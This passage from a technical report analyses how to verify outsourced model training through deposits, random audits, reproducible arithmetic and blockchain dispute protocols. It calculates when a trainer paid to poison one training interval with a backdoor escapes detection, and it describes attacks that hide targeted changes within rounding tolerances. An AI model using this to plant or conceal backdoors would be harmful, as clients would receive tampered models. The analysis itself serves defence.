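A large enough deposit satisfies this condition even when tests are rare and badly paid. But the checker will stay in the system only if its average pay covers *C* and the interest it could have earned on its deposit. Mamageishvili and Felten find that the cheapest design makes tests rare and payments large, and that the average payment then approaches *C*. For the illustrative job, the checker could have a one-in-ten chance of receiving slightly more than $100,000. The client would still pay at least $10,000 per job on average, so it would save little compared with hiring a second trainer, and the checker's income would be very irregular.

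Conway and colleagues adopted the attention test for opML and put its cost at $0.002 per request. That is twice the $0.001 cost of the computation, though they describe it as very low. Their condition for diligence is that the fine multiplied by the chance of a test exceeds *C*, which makes working better than being lazy. But a checker that always works and always finds honest results still loses *C* every time, so it would leave unless it were paid separately.

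*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) presents the most detailed design, the Randomized Attention Test for rollups. When a claimant posts the root hash of the rollup's state, a smart contract occasionally picks one checker and requests the two hashes directly beneath the root in the Merkle tree. A checker that has processed the transactions knows them. The contract hashes the pair and compares the result with the root. A mismatch starts a dispute, and a checker that doesn't answer in time pays a penalty.

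Checkers stay attentive if checking a claim costs each of them no more than the penalty multiplied by their chance of being tested on it. Lee assumes that a checker costs $600 a month to run and that the rollup posts a claim every ten minutes, so checking costs $0.139 per claim. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, the contract needs to test only 0.28% of claims, and each checker would face a test about once every 25 days.

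At $10,000 per check, the same test rate would require a penalty of about $36 million. Testing rarely saves only on blockchain messages, which cost very little compared with a training run, so a training network would do better to test its checker on every job. A penalty just above $10,000 would then be enough. But a checker that has to prove its work on every job is in effect a second trainer, and the network would have to pay it like one.

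Passing an attention test also doesn't prove that a checker could win a dispute. Lee mentions a 2024 incident on the rollup Kroma, involving a misconfigured virtual machine, as a reminder that a checker can follow the chain correctly and still be unable to submit a valid fraud proof.

*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) replaces the test with a lottery. Its checkers, called watchtowers, replay a rollup's transactions and hash the record of all the intermediate states. Nobody publishes this record, so a watchtower can get the hash only by doing the work or from somebody who has. Each watchtower then uses its secret key to turn the hash into a number that only it can produce but others can verify. If the number is low enough, the watchtower wins a bounty. The bounty must exceed the cost of the work divided by the chance of winning, so with a 10% chance, the bounty for the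 illustrative job must be more than $100,000.

The other watchtowers compare the winner's entry with their own records, and a watchtower that submits a false entry loses its deposit. Sheng and colleagues prove that each watchtower does best by working, whatever the others do, unless they all agree to use the same invented record. They tested the system with ten operators watching two rollups on an Ethereum test network. Needing a second watchtower to verify the winner is a serious drawback for training, because at least two checkers would have to rerun the whole job, at a cost of $20,000 on top of the original run.

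### Planted errors

Another approach is to keep false claims more frequent than *C*/(*R* + *L*), so that the checker always checks. Mamageishvili and Felten point out that no rational claimant would lie that often to a checker that always checks, so the protocol's designer would have to post the false claims.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes Truebit, a system built on this idea. It rejects the one-honest-trainer assumption as unrealistic, on the grounds that hardly anybody would loyally check other people's computations without pay. Truebit works as follows:

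1. The party that runs the task, called the solver, commits to the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong.
2. A secret random string, which the solver committed to earlier, and the hash of the next block on Ethereum together determine whether an error is due. This happens for about one task in a thousand.
3. The solver puts forward the wrong answer if an error is due and the right one otherwise. Checkers decide whether to challenge it before the solver reveals the secret string.
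4. If the solver planted the error, the checkers who challenged it win a jackpot. The client still gets the right answer, because the solver then has to reveal the other one.

This would work technically for training. The wrong answer can be any random string, since nobody can tell that a hash is wrong without running the job. The solver therefore doesn't have to train a second model.

Funding the jackpots is a bigger problem. If one job in a thousand contains a planted error, the jackpot for a $10,000 check has to be $10 million for checkers to break even. Truebit caps each jackpot at a third of its prize fund, so the fund would need $30 million. Truebit pays for jackpots with a tax on clients, which *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* estimates at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. For the illustrative job, the tax would be $50,000 to $500,000. The rate is high partly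 because several checkers may challenge the same error, and Truebit shrinks the total payout when they do, and partly because people may demand extra pay for such an irregular income.

A network could plant errors in one job out of ten and offer jackpots of $100,000 instead. Checkers could tolerate the irregular payouts more easily, but the average cost would still be $10,000 per checker and job. Landis also warns that somebody has to cover the deposits forfeited over planted errors. If only the organisation behind a rollup planted errors, checkers might examine its claims and ignore everyone else's. Landis suggests hiding rewards even in correct results, where a proper search would find them.

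*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) applies a similar idea to training. The trainer divides the job into stages and deliberately alters some of them to plant flags, and a checker earns a reward for each flag it finds in the stages it checks. There are two types of flag, because with only one, a checker that got a different result from the trainer's could report a flag without ruling out fraud. Now it has to do more work to identify the type. A checker that guesses the type is wrong half the time, and when it is, it pays a penalty larger than the reward.

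The flags make checking profitable even if no trainer cheats, but they also make fraud harder to detect. A lazy checker that finds a dishonest stage may assume it is a flag and report one of the two flag types at random. *SEDULity* (2025), which builds on the same design, puts the chance of detecting fraud in a dishonest stage at one half with flags, compared with certainty in the original scheme without them.

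### Rerunning part of the job

The obstacle to all these remedies is that a full check costs as much as the job. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* suggests checking only part of the job. One trainer runs the whole job, stores several checkpoints and commits to them. The blockchain picks one interval between checkpoints at random, and a second provider, the verifier, reruns only that interval. If their results for the interval differ, the referee settles the dispute in the usual way.

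In the illustrative job, 20 intervals of 400 steps each cost $500 to run. If the verifier checks one interval, the job takes 5% more computing.

This is enough to discourage skipping work. A trainer that skips one interval saves at most $500 and has a one-in-20 chance of losing its $12,000 fee, an average loss of $600. If it skips a fraction *s* of the intervals, it saves $10,000 × *s* and loses an average of $12,000 × *s*. Skipping work loses money even without a deposit, because the fee is larger than the cost of the job. Spreading the skipped steps over more intervals makes detection more likely, and skipping a few steps in every interval makes it certain.

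The margin is thin, though, and the trainer again profits from skipping work if the verifier reruns its interval less than 83% of the time and otherwise just approves it. A deposit of $24,000 lowers this threshold to 28%, because a trainer that loses a dispute then forfeits $36,000 in total.

The verifier faces the dilemma on a smaller scale, since it can save $500 by approving the interval without running it. To prevent this, the client can send the verifier the checkpoint at the start of the interval and ask for the hash of the checkpoint at the end. The trainer has already committed to all its checkpoints through a Merkle root, but it reveals its hash for the end of the interval only after the verifier has submitted one. The verifier then can't copy the answer unless the trainer secretly provides it. Paying the verifier at the trainer's rate costs the client $600, compared with $12,000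 for a full second run.

### Deterring a single poisoned interval

Partial checks are much weaker against a trainer that does all the work but poisons a small part of it. Suppose somebody offers the trainer $100,000 for a backdoor, which the trainer can plant by adding poisoned data in one interval. The poisoned run costs the same $10,000 as an honest one, and the verifier has a one-in-20 chance of picking that interval.

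Let *F* be the fee, *C* the cost of the run, *V* the value of the backdoor, *p* the chance of detection and *D* the deposit. An honest trainer earns *F* − *C*. A trainer that plants the backdoor earns on average

(1 − *p*)(*F* + *V*) − *C* − *pD*

Honesty pays better if

*F* − *C* > (1 − *p*)(*F* + *V*) − *C* − *pD*

Cancelling *C* and moving the terms in *F* and *D* to one side gives

*p*(*F* + *D*) > (1 − *p*)*V*

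and therefore

*D* > (1 − *p*)*V*/*p* − *F*

With the figures above, the deposit must exceed 0.95 × $100,000/0.05 − $12,000, or $1,888,000. Su and colleagues derive a more general formula for OVIG, their scheme in which a committee replays random stretches of a training run. Their formula also accounts for the computing cost that a cheating trainer avoids and for audits that wrongly reject honest work, both of which raise the required deposit. When both are zero, it reduces to the formula above.

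If the verifier used flags and caught only half of the dishonest intervals it examined, *p* would fall to one in 40 and the deposit would rise to $3,888,000. The deposit also rises almost in proportion to the backdoor's value. With *p* at one in 20, a backdoor worth $1 million requires a deposit of about $19 million.

The client can lower the deposit by paying for more checks. The table below adds the cost of rerunning the intervals to the interest that a trainer gives up on its deposit, at a rate of 5% a year with the deposit locked for one month. Both figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

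| Intervals checked | Chance of detection | Cost of rerunning | Minimum deposit | Lost interest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $500 | $1,888,000 | $7,867 | $8,367 |
| 2 | 10% | $1,000 | $888,000 | $3,700 | $4,700 |
| 4 | 20% | $2,000 | $388,000 | $1,617 | $3,617 |
| 10 | 50% | $5,000 | $88,000 | $367 | $5,367 |
| 18 | 90% | $9,000 | None | None | $9,000 |

Four checks are the cheapest choice here, costing less than a third as much as a second trainer. But few small companies could lock up $388,000 to earn $2,000, so the client would have a smaller pool of mostly large trainers to choose from. If the deposit stays at $24,000, the verifier has to check 15 of the 20 intervals. Landis similarly concludes that random checks on rollups have to cover nearly everything if an attacker stands to gain far more than its deposit.

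The verifier could also spend the same $500 rerunning 400 single steps chosen from the whole run instead of one continuous interval. Its chance of finding a single poisoned step would still be 5%. But if the backdoor needed ten, the chance of finding at least one would be about 40%, even if all ten were in the same interval, and the minimum deposit would fall to about $137,000.

To do this with little computation, the verifier needs the saved state from just before each chosen step. Saving these states is impractical for a full model, but may be feasible for a LoRA job, whose checkpoints are small. Otherwise, the verifier has to start from the nearest earlier checkpoint and replay the steps in between. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured this extra replay in *ReplayAudit*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps and planted three violations.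 Their verifier was set to check ten random steps, but stopped at the eighth when it found a false record. By then it had replayed 34 steps. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

Xia and colleagues also tried sampling more heavily from steps where the trainer's own records showed unusual changes in the loss (the model's error) or unusually large updates to the weights. When the violation was a fourfold increase in the learning rate, the verifier needed far fewer samples than with purely random sampling for a 90% chance of checking a bad step, and the audit took 49% or 67% less time, depending on how many steps the researchers had altered. When the violation was a skipped update, the records didn't help locate it, and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random sampling. The researchers set these sample sizes knowing which steps were bad, which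 a real client would not know. A trainer that knows how the verifier chooses steps could also report smoother numbers, so a client worried about backdoors has good reason to stay close to random sampling.

Making runs exactly repeatable slowed the training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50% in Xia and colleagues' tests, depending on the length of the training texts. For the illustrative job, that would add $1,300 to $5,000 to the cost, possibly more than the trainer's whole profit. A second full run also needs exact repeatability, so this expense isn't specific to partial checks. Su and colleagues avoid the expense by tolerating small differences, and report that their audits add 14.3% to total computation.

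Deposits also don't deter saboteurs who don't mind losing them. Suppose 20% of trainers would poison one interval regardless of the penalty. A client who hires one trainer and has an honest verifier check one interval in 20 would accept a poisoned model 19% of the time. Hiring two independently chosen trainers instead would reduce that to at most 4%.

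## Separating honest numerical error from fraud

Trainers with different owners and hosts often have different GPUs, which can give slightly different results for the same calculation. Two honest trainers can therefore return different models. If the referee requires identical results, at least one of them will lose its deposit.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers usually store a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits, so they round after each operation. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

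A GPU splits a long sum among many cores, then combines the parts. GPU models differ in their number of cores and the size of their memory caches, so they add the parts in different orders. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first because GPUs keep many digits, but they grow because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, while runs on different types diverged steadily.

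Suppose one trainer in the illustrative job uses A100 GPUs and the other uses H100s. Both trainers are honest, but their checkpoints differ slightly, so the hashes don't match. The search leads the referee to the first sum that the two GPUs added in different orders. If the referee's chip happens to produce the same result as the A100, the trainer using H100s loses its $24,000 deposit.

The client could require every trainer to use the same GPU model and divide the work among the same number of GPUs. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists an overhead of only 2% for this kind of repeatability in NVIDIA's Megatron Core software. The referee might not need the same GPU, since *Hawkeye* (2026) describes work on reproducing GPU matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. But requiring one GPU model would leave the client with fewer trainers to choose from, and a flaw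 in that GPU model could affect all of them.

### Fixing the order of every sum

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues wrote for Verde, makes different GPUs add in the same order. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a separate sum. RepOps computes many entries at once, but adds the terms within each entry one after another. This leaves some of the GPU's cores idle. The table shows how much longer training took than with PyTorch, the usual software:

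| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), full training | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT, full training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, full training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, full training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, LoRA fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

If an ordinary run of the illustrative job costs $10,000, an overhead of 126% raises the cost to $22,600, nearly twice the trainer's fee.

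The 2025 version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU and only with 32-bit numbers (FP32). Large language models usually need many GPUs, and most are trained with numbers of 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory. Gensyn has since removed both limits. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 H100 GPUs, mostly with 8-bit multiplication. Anyone can rerun a single step of the training on one NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same bits.

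Getting identical results on different hardware required a fixed order of addition, the same random numbers on every chip, and an order of training data that did not depend on the number of GPUs. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps now makes all other hardware do the same.

Training with RepOps took 5.2 times as long as with optimised 16-bit PyTorch on all 48 GPUs, and 6.8 times as long on eight. When RepOps also used 16-bit numbers, training took 12.2 times as long on eight GPUs. The 2025 overheads were probably smaller partly because the PyTorch runs in that comparison also used 32-bit numbers. If the illustrative job took 5.2 times as long, it would cost $52,000.

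Rhyner and colleagues may have found a method that needs less computation. If a computer keeps every digit of a sum and rounds only once at the end, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. This usually takes too much extra computation, but 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a GPU's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can often hold the exact sum. In one test, it had enough digits for 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplication. Their software identifies many of these cases with little computation and uses slower exact arithmetic for the rest.

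In a test of 200 training steps with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced identical states. Exact training took 12% to 60% longer than ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs, and up to 77% longer for smaller ones. An increase of 12% to 60% would add $1,200 to $6,000 to the cost of the illustrative job. The method works only for 4-bit training, which might not suit every client's model.

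### Recording how numbers were rounded

Another way to remove small differences is to calculate with extra digits and then round them off. This sometimes fails, as an example from Srivastava and colleagues shows. Adding 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic gives 23.3828144 in one order and 23.3828125 in another. The nearest 16-bit numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, and their midpoint is 23.3828125. The first sum rounds up and the second rounds down, so rounding makes the difference about 8,000 times larger.

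Srivastava and colleagues solve this by having the trainer record some of its rounding decisions. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. When a number is close to halfway between two 32-bit values, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down. An auditor repeating the run on another GPU follows those records wherever its own rounding would have differed.

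This gave identical results for every pairing of the three GPU types, both for ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million parameters) and for GPT-2 (a language model with 117 million). It took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is the bigger problem. After compression, the notes took up 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. At 20 MB per step, the illustrative job's 8,000 steps would need 160 GB. But each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens (pieces of text), and the notes grow with the number of tokens. With a thousand times as many tokens per step, the total would be about 160 TB even for this small model. Almost all of that storage is wasted, because the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step.

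A dishonest trainer could choose how to round the borderline numbers. If it knew the auditor's GPU and found 20 such numbers in a step, it could choose among about a million versions of that step. Every version would still follow the client's data and settings, so the trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what it could achieve. Arun and colleagues also object that the method relies on hardware differences staying within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

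The notes also make it harder to use two independent trainers, because the second needs the first one's notes to get the same result.

### Accepting small differences

Tolerance-based checks accept any result that is close enough, so trainers can use ordinary software. TAO uses these checks for finished models, and OVIG uses them for training. OVIG compares only short stretches of training, because two full runs on different GPUs can drift too far apart for a comparison of their final results to be useful.

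At the end of a stretch, the committee computes the gradient (the direction in which each weight should change) for its own weights and for the provider's, using the same batch of data. It then checks that the differences between the two gradients stay within set limits, including limits on small groups of unusually large differences, which an average could hide.

Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recording the largest differences. They tripled these limits for audits. They then tested four kinds of cheating: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precision and altering the input data. The committee's check caught every case, and the differences averaged more than 700 times the permitted size.

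Honest work sometimes fails the check too. Su and colleagues found false-rejection rates of up to 0.433% before they tripled the limits. Even with the wider limits, the rate reached 1.1% when they calibrated on one dataset and audited training on another. These rates are per stretch, so if a client audited 25 stretches and each independently had a 1.1% chance of failing, an honest provider would fail the audit 24% of the time. Clients should therefore calibrate the limits on their own data.

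Yao and colleagues found no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs of TAO. This is encouraging, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

### What a tolerance can hide

A cheater can make any change that stays within the limits. Yao and colleagues reached a success rate of up to 2.4% against Qwen3-8B with limits that honest rounding should satisfy at least 99.93% of the time. With looser limits that honest rounding could never exceed, they made BERT-large, a text classifier, give a chosen wrong answer in up to 59% of attempts. To leave cheaters little room, a network therefore has to accept some risk of false alarms.

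Su and colleagues tried a similar attack on training, in which a provider adds a small term to each gradient to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. With no check, the attack changed 86 of 100 targeted predictions by Qwen3-4B. To pass OVIG's check, the provider had to shrink the term to about a millionth of its full strength, and the attack then changed none of the predictions. An older method measures only the overall distance between two sets of weights. With stretches of 2,000 steps, the same attack could pass that check and still change every targeted prediction.

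These experiments don't cover every way to exploit the remaining tolerance. OVIG isn't meant to catch cheating whose effect on the gradients is too small to detect, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks that tamper directly with the optimizer state. Exact matching gives a client worried about backdoors a stronger guarantee, if the client can accept slower training.

### When the hardware is wrong

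Exact matching can also flag an honest trainer whose chip gets a calculation wrong. In silent data corruption, a hardware fault produces a wrong number without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed such faults for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. They caused only 1.4% of Meta's unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Google estimated that such a fault occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

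Meta's figures imply one silent fault per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the illustrative job takes 4,000 GPU-hours and has about a 0.11% chance of a silent fault. The true rate may be higher, because Meta could count only the faults it noticed.

Some faults are hard to notice. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted numbers in different parts of small language models. Errors in the calculations that determine which words a model attends to barely affected the loss at first, but did the most lasting damage. The paper's protection system adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time, or $165 to $676 for the illustrative job. It keeps training close to normal, but even one wrong bit that it misses would change the trainer's hash.

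The risk also varies between trainers. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster, found that faults often develop with age and appear only with certain data. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. An honest trainer with such a GPU could lose several deposits before finding the cause.

### How false verdicts limit deposits

False slashing means confiscating an honest trainer's deposit because of a rounding difference or a hardware fault. If it happens in 0.1% of jobs, a trainer with a $1 million deposit loses an average of $1,000 per job, half its $2,000 profit.

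Let *e* be the false-slashing rate, with *F*, *C* and *D* again standing for the fee, the cost of an honest run and the deposit. A trainer that loses its deposit also loses its fee, so its average profit from honest work is

(1 − *e*)*F* − *C* − *eD*

Honest work therefore breaks even or better only if

*D* ≤ (*F* − *C*)/*e* − *F*

| False-slashing rate | Average loss from a $1 million deposit | Largest deposit at which honest work breaks even |
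|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | $19,988,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,988,000 |
| 0.5% | $5,000 | $388,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $188,000 |

The deposit must also be large enough to deter cheating. As before, *p* is the chance of detection and *V* the value of the backdoor. If a cheater also saves *S* on computing, Su and colleagues show that honesty pays better when

(*p* − *e*)(*F* + *D*) > *S* + (1 − *p*)*V*

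A deposit can make honesty more profitable than cheating only if cheaters are more likely to fail an audit (probability *p*) than honest trainers are (probability *e*). If the two are equally likely to fail, *p* − *e* is zero and no deposit is large enough.

If the protocol audits one interval in 20 and a backdoor is worth $100,000, the minimum deposit is $1,888,000 if honest trainers never lose their deposits. It rises to about $2,099,000 at the 0.5% false-slashing rate that Su and colleagues assume for their deposit calculations. An honest trainer would then lose an average of $10,556 per job to false slashing, far more than its $2,000 profit.

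For some jobs, no deposit is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough for honest trainers. Combining the two conditions shows that a suitable deposit exists only if

*e* < *p*(*F* − *C*) / (*S* + (1 − *p*)*V* + *F* − *C*)

If the client checks one interval, the false-slashing rate has to be below about 0.10%, slightly less than the estimated rate of silent faults. Checking four intervals raises the limit to 0.49%. A client facing a rate of 0.5% could instead raise the trainers' fee, by about $8,560 if it checks one interval but only about $50 if it checks four. These calculations leave out the interest that trainers lose on their deposits.

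### Missed deadlines

Ordinary breakdowns are much more common than silent faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours in Meta's run on 16,384 GPUs, or one per 45,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, the chance of a breakdown is about 8% during the illustrative job and about 0.5% during the 421 steps that a trainer reruns in a dispute.

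After a breakdown, a trainer can normally restart from its latest checkpoint. During a dispute, however, the delay could make it miss a deadline and lose even though its result is correct. *Minder* (Deng, Shi et al., 2025) reports that a large training job can have two faults a day on average, and that these may stop it for hours. Deadlines for reruns should allow for stoppages of at least that length. A network could also let a trainer pay for an extension, which would be cheaper for an honest trainer than losing its deposit. Extensions need a limit, or a cheater could use them to delay the client indefinitely.

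### Appeals, reruns and smaller penalties

An appeal can correct a referee's mistake. If a hardware fault affects the referee's calculation, rerunning the disputed operator on another machine takes little computation and will probably reveal the error. Repeating an OVIG audit with a new committee could also help, but not if the limits are wrong for the client's dataset.

An appeal can't help a trainer whose own chip made the error, because the result really is wrong. But the trainer may discover the error when it reruns the disputed stretch. A temporary fault is unlikely to happen again, so the new result probably won't match the old commitment. If it doesn't, the trainer can't honestly defend that commitment. The rules could then let it withdraw for a smaller penalty, provided it has also rerun the stretch on a different GPU in case the first one is defective.

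Cheaters would also withdraw as soon as somebody challenged them, so the smaller penalty must still deter fraud unless the network can tell a fault from a deliberate change. The referee's findings can help distinguish them in some cases. If a trainer used the wrong learning rate or left out an operation, a calculation error is an unlikely explanation. If one output is wrong and everything around it is correct, a hardware fault is plausible, but a cheater could also have inserted a false gradient there.

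A trainer's record could help distinguish honest error from fraud. If honest faults are independent and occur in 0.1% of jobs, the chance of two or more in ten jobs is about 0.0045%. A network might therefore take a small part of the deposit for the first isolated error and all of it for the second. That would work reasonably well against a trainer that regularly skips work to save money, but it would be dangerous against one that needs to cheat only once to earn $100,000 from a backdoor.

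Penalties could also depend on how certain the error is. In TAO, a result outside the worst-case rounding limits is much stronger evidence of error than one outside only the tighter, measured limits. The network could reject both results but take the full deposit only in the first case. Under OVIG's simpler rules, the provider loses its fee and either a fixed part or all of its deposit if any audited stretch fails.

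### When everyone uses the same library

While developing OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues found the kind of bug that, in a shared library, can make everyone who uses it fail in the same way. In 8-bit arithmetic, part of their attention calculation produced gradients of zero, so some of the model wasn't learning properly. They investigated only once the overall size of the gradients had begun to rise slowly, after about 116 billion tokens of training.

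Auditors using the faulty code would have reproduced the same zeros. RepOps is also proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for bugs or write a compatible replacement.

Tolerance-based checks allow trainers to use different libraries, so a serious bug in one library would probably cause a visible difference. Exact arithmetic could allow different libraries without a tolerance. Separately written libraries would return identical sums even if they added the numbers in different orders, as long as they used the same number formats and final rounding. Rhyner and colleagues have demonstrated this across two brands of GPU, but only with their own software on both.

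## Sizing deposits so that honest parties cannot be outspent

An honest trainer can have the correct result and still lose because it runs out of money. Suppose a training network lets anyone post a rival result for the illustrative job. Refuting each one costs the honest trainer $600, of which $526 is for recomputation and $74 is for blockchain fees. If each post required a $100 deposit, an attacker with $10,000 could post 100 different fakes, and the honest trainer would need $60,000 to refute them all. With $18,000, it would have to stop after 30, and one of the remaining fakes could win.

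A deposit has to punish a proven cheat and also make false results so expensive to post that an attacker runs out of money before the honest side does.

The network could instead let the honest trainer face its opponents one at a time, so that it collects its winnings from one dispute before paying for the next. But then the attacker could use the same 100 fakes to hold up the result for months. Dispute protocols differ mainly in how much delay they allow and how much risk that the honest trainer will be outspent.

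A client who hires two trainers and lets nobody else take part faces little risk from either attack, because the honest trainer has only one opponent. Rollups let anyone take part, so their designers have had to deal with both attacks.

### Arbitrum's first protocol

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute protocol that the rollup Arbitrum used from 2020. Anyone who posted a claim about the rollup's state put down a deposit. Parties with conflicting claims then disputed them one-on-one, using the binary search from refereed delegation. Each side had a total of one challenge period, about a week, to make its moves, so a dispute could take up to two challenge periods. The loser forfeited its deposit and could not take part again.

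Each party could be in only one dispute at a time, which made a delay attack possible. An attacker with *N* accounts posts a false claim from one of them and backs the correct claim with the other *N* − 1. The account with the false claim disputes each of the others in turn before it faces an honest party, and each of them loses on purpose, as slowly as it can. This delays the result by roughly 2*N* challenge periods and costs the attacker *N* deposits. Ten accounts could cause a delay of about 20 weeks. To keep the honest parties waiting, the attacker has to control the order in which Ethereum processes transactions, and Alvarez and colleagues conservatively assume that it can.

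Running all the disputes at once would have prevented the delay but made it easier for attackers to exhaust honest parties' funds. Honest parties could not reliably recognise each other, so each had to put down its own deposit and fight every attacker separately. Five honest parties facing 20 attackers would have fought 100 disputes. They would also have had to split each confiscated deposit five ways, which might not have covered their costs. Arbitrum kept the rule of one dispute at a time and let only approved parties take part.

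### How BoLD limits the delay

BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay, is the protocol that Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, designed as a replacement. It works as follows:

1. As in Dave, whoever posts a claim commits to the whole history of the computation, so an attacker can't back the correct claim and then defend it badly.
2. A claim belongs to no particular account, so honest parties can take over from one another without knowing or trusting each other.
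3. One deposit on the correct claim is enough for the whole honest side. An attacker has to pay a deposit for every false claim.
4. All disputes run at the same time. Each claim has a timer that runs only while nobody has posted a conflicting claim about the same stretch of the computation.
5. When two claims conflict, the parties split them in half, and each half gets its own timer. They keep splitting the disputed halves until they reach a single step, which the contract checks.
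6. The contract adds up the timers along each path from the original claim down to its smallest pieces, and counts only the path with the lowest total. The first original claim to reach a threshold of about one challenge period wins.

Suppose the correct claim's timer runs for two days, then stops when an attacker posts a rival claim. The honest side splits its claim, answers each of the attacker's moves and proves the disputed step, which gives that step unlimited time. The timers on the undisputed pieces keep running. After about 4.4 more days, the correct claim reaches 6.4 days, which Arbitrum gives as its default challenge period. The false claim can't catch up, because it includes a step that nobody can prove, and the timers on the path to that step have stopped.

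If the attacker also keeps the honest side's messages off Ethereum for a week, the dispute can take two challenge periods. Posting more false claims doesn't lengthen the dispute.

To avoid hashing every state, BoLD works on three levels. The parties first commit to a coarse history with relatively few states, find the stretch where they disagree, and then commit to a finer history of that stretch alone. Verde's checkpoints every 400, 20 and 1 steps are a similar compromise.

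This saving makes it easier to exhaust the honest side's funds, because each new commitment needs its own deposit. According to Arbitrum's documentation on the economics of disputes, an attacker that makes *N* deposits at one level can force the honest side to make *N* deposits at the level below. The attacker can then abandon the dispute without making any deposits at that lower level. The honest side gets its money back at the end, but it needs enough money to make the deposits in the first place.

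### What Arbitrum One charges

On Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum rollup, posting a claim requires a deposit of 3,600 ETH. The two lower levels require deposits of 555 and 79 ETH.

A false claim can delay everybody's withdrawals by about a week, so Arbitrum starts from the cost of that delay. It pessimistically assumes that all users want to withdraw at once. In October 2024 they had about $3.4 billion in the contract that holds the rollup's assets on Ethereum. If they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would have cost them

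$3.4 billion × 0.05 ÷ 52 = $3.27 million

The documentation recommends a deposit of more than $3.7 million. At the price it uses for ETH, about $2,560, the actual 3,600 ETH was worth $9.2 million, so the cost of delay sets only a lower limit. The choice of deposits also took account of transaction fees and the resource ratio, which is what an attacker must spend for each unit the honest side must spend:

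resource ratio = (attacker's fees + attacker's deposits) / (honest side's fees + honest side's deposits)

Alvarez and colleagues leave the honest side's top-level deposit out of this ratio because somebody has to make that deposit even if nobody attacks. An honest party that budgets only from the ratio will therefore be 3,600 ETH short.

For Arbitrum One, Arbitrum gives a ratio of 6.46 between the attacker's costs and the honest side's, assuming very high Ethereum transaction fees (500 gwei, or billionths of an ETH, per unit of computation). But its *BoLD FAQ* says an attacker has to pay ten times as much as the honest side, so about $100 million is enough to defend against a $1 billion attack.

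The tenfold figure seems to be a design aim. Alvarez and colleagues use it as an example of what realistic deposits could achieve, and the documentation on economics, which also mentions it, says that BoLD as deployed will achieve 6.46. The deposits themselves support the lower figure. To keep a constant ratio, each level's deposit has to exceed the one below by about that factor:

| Level | Actual deposit | Multiple of the level below | Deposit for a tenfold ratio |
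|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about the rollup's state | 3,600 ETH | 6.5 | 7,900 ETH |
| Range of steps | 555 ETH | 7.0 | 790 ETH |
| Single steps | 79 ETH | – | 79 ETH |

The figures in the last column are valid only if the lowest deposit stays at 79 ETH. An assessor should use the ratio of 6.46, which means that defending against a $1 billion attack requires about $155 million. The FAQ also lists 1,110 ETH as the lower-level deposits needed to resolve a dispute fully, but the deposits of 555 and 79 ETH add up to only 634. Some of its figures may therefore come from an earlier plan.

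A higher ratio would protect the honest side better but would make every deposit larger. Arbitrum calculates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH.

The currency of the deposits matters too. Arbitrum takes deposits in ETH rather than its own token, ARB. Its stated reason is that an attacker who seemed to have a chance of winning might drive down the price of ARB. Further false claims would then be cheaper, which would improve the attacker's chances and could push the price down again. A training network that takes deposits in its own token would run the same risk.

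### Deployment and real disputes

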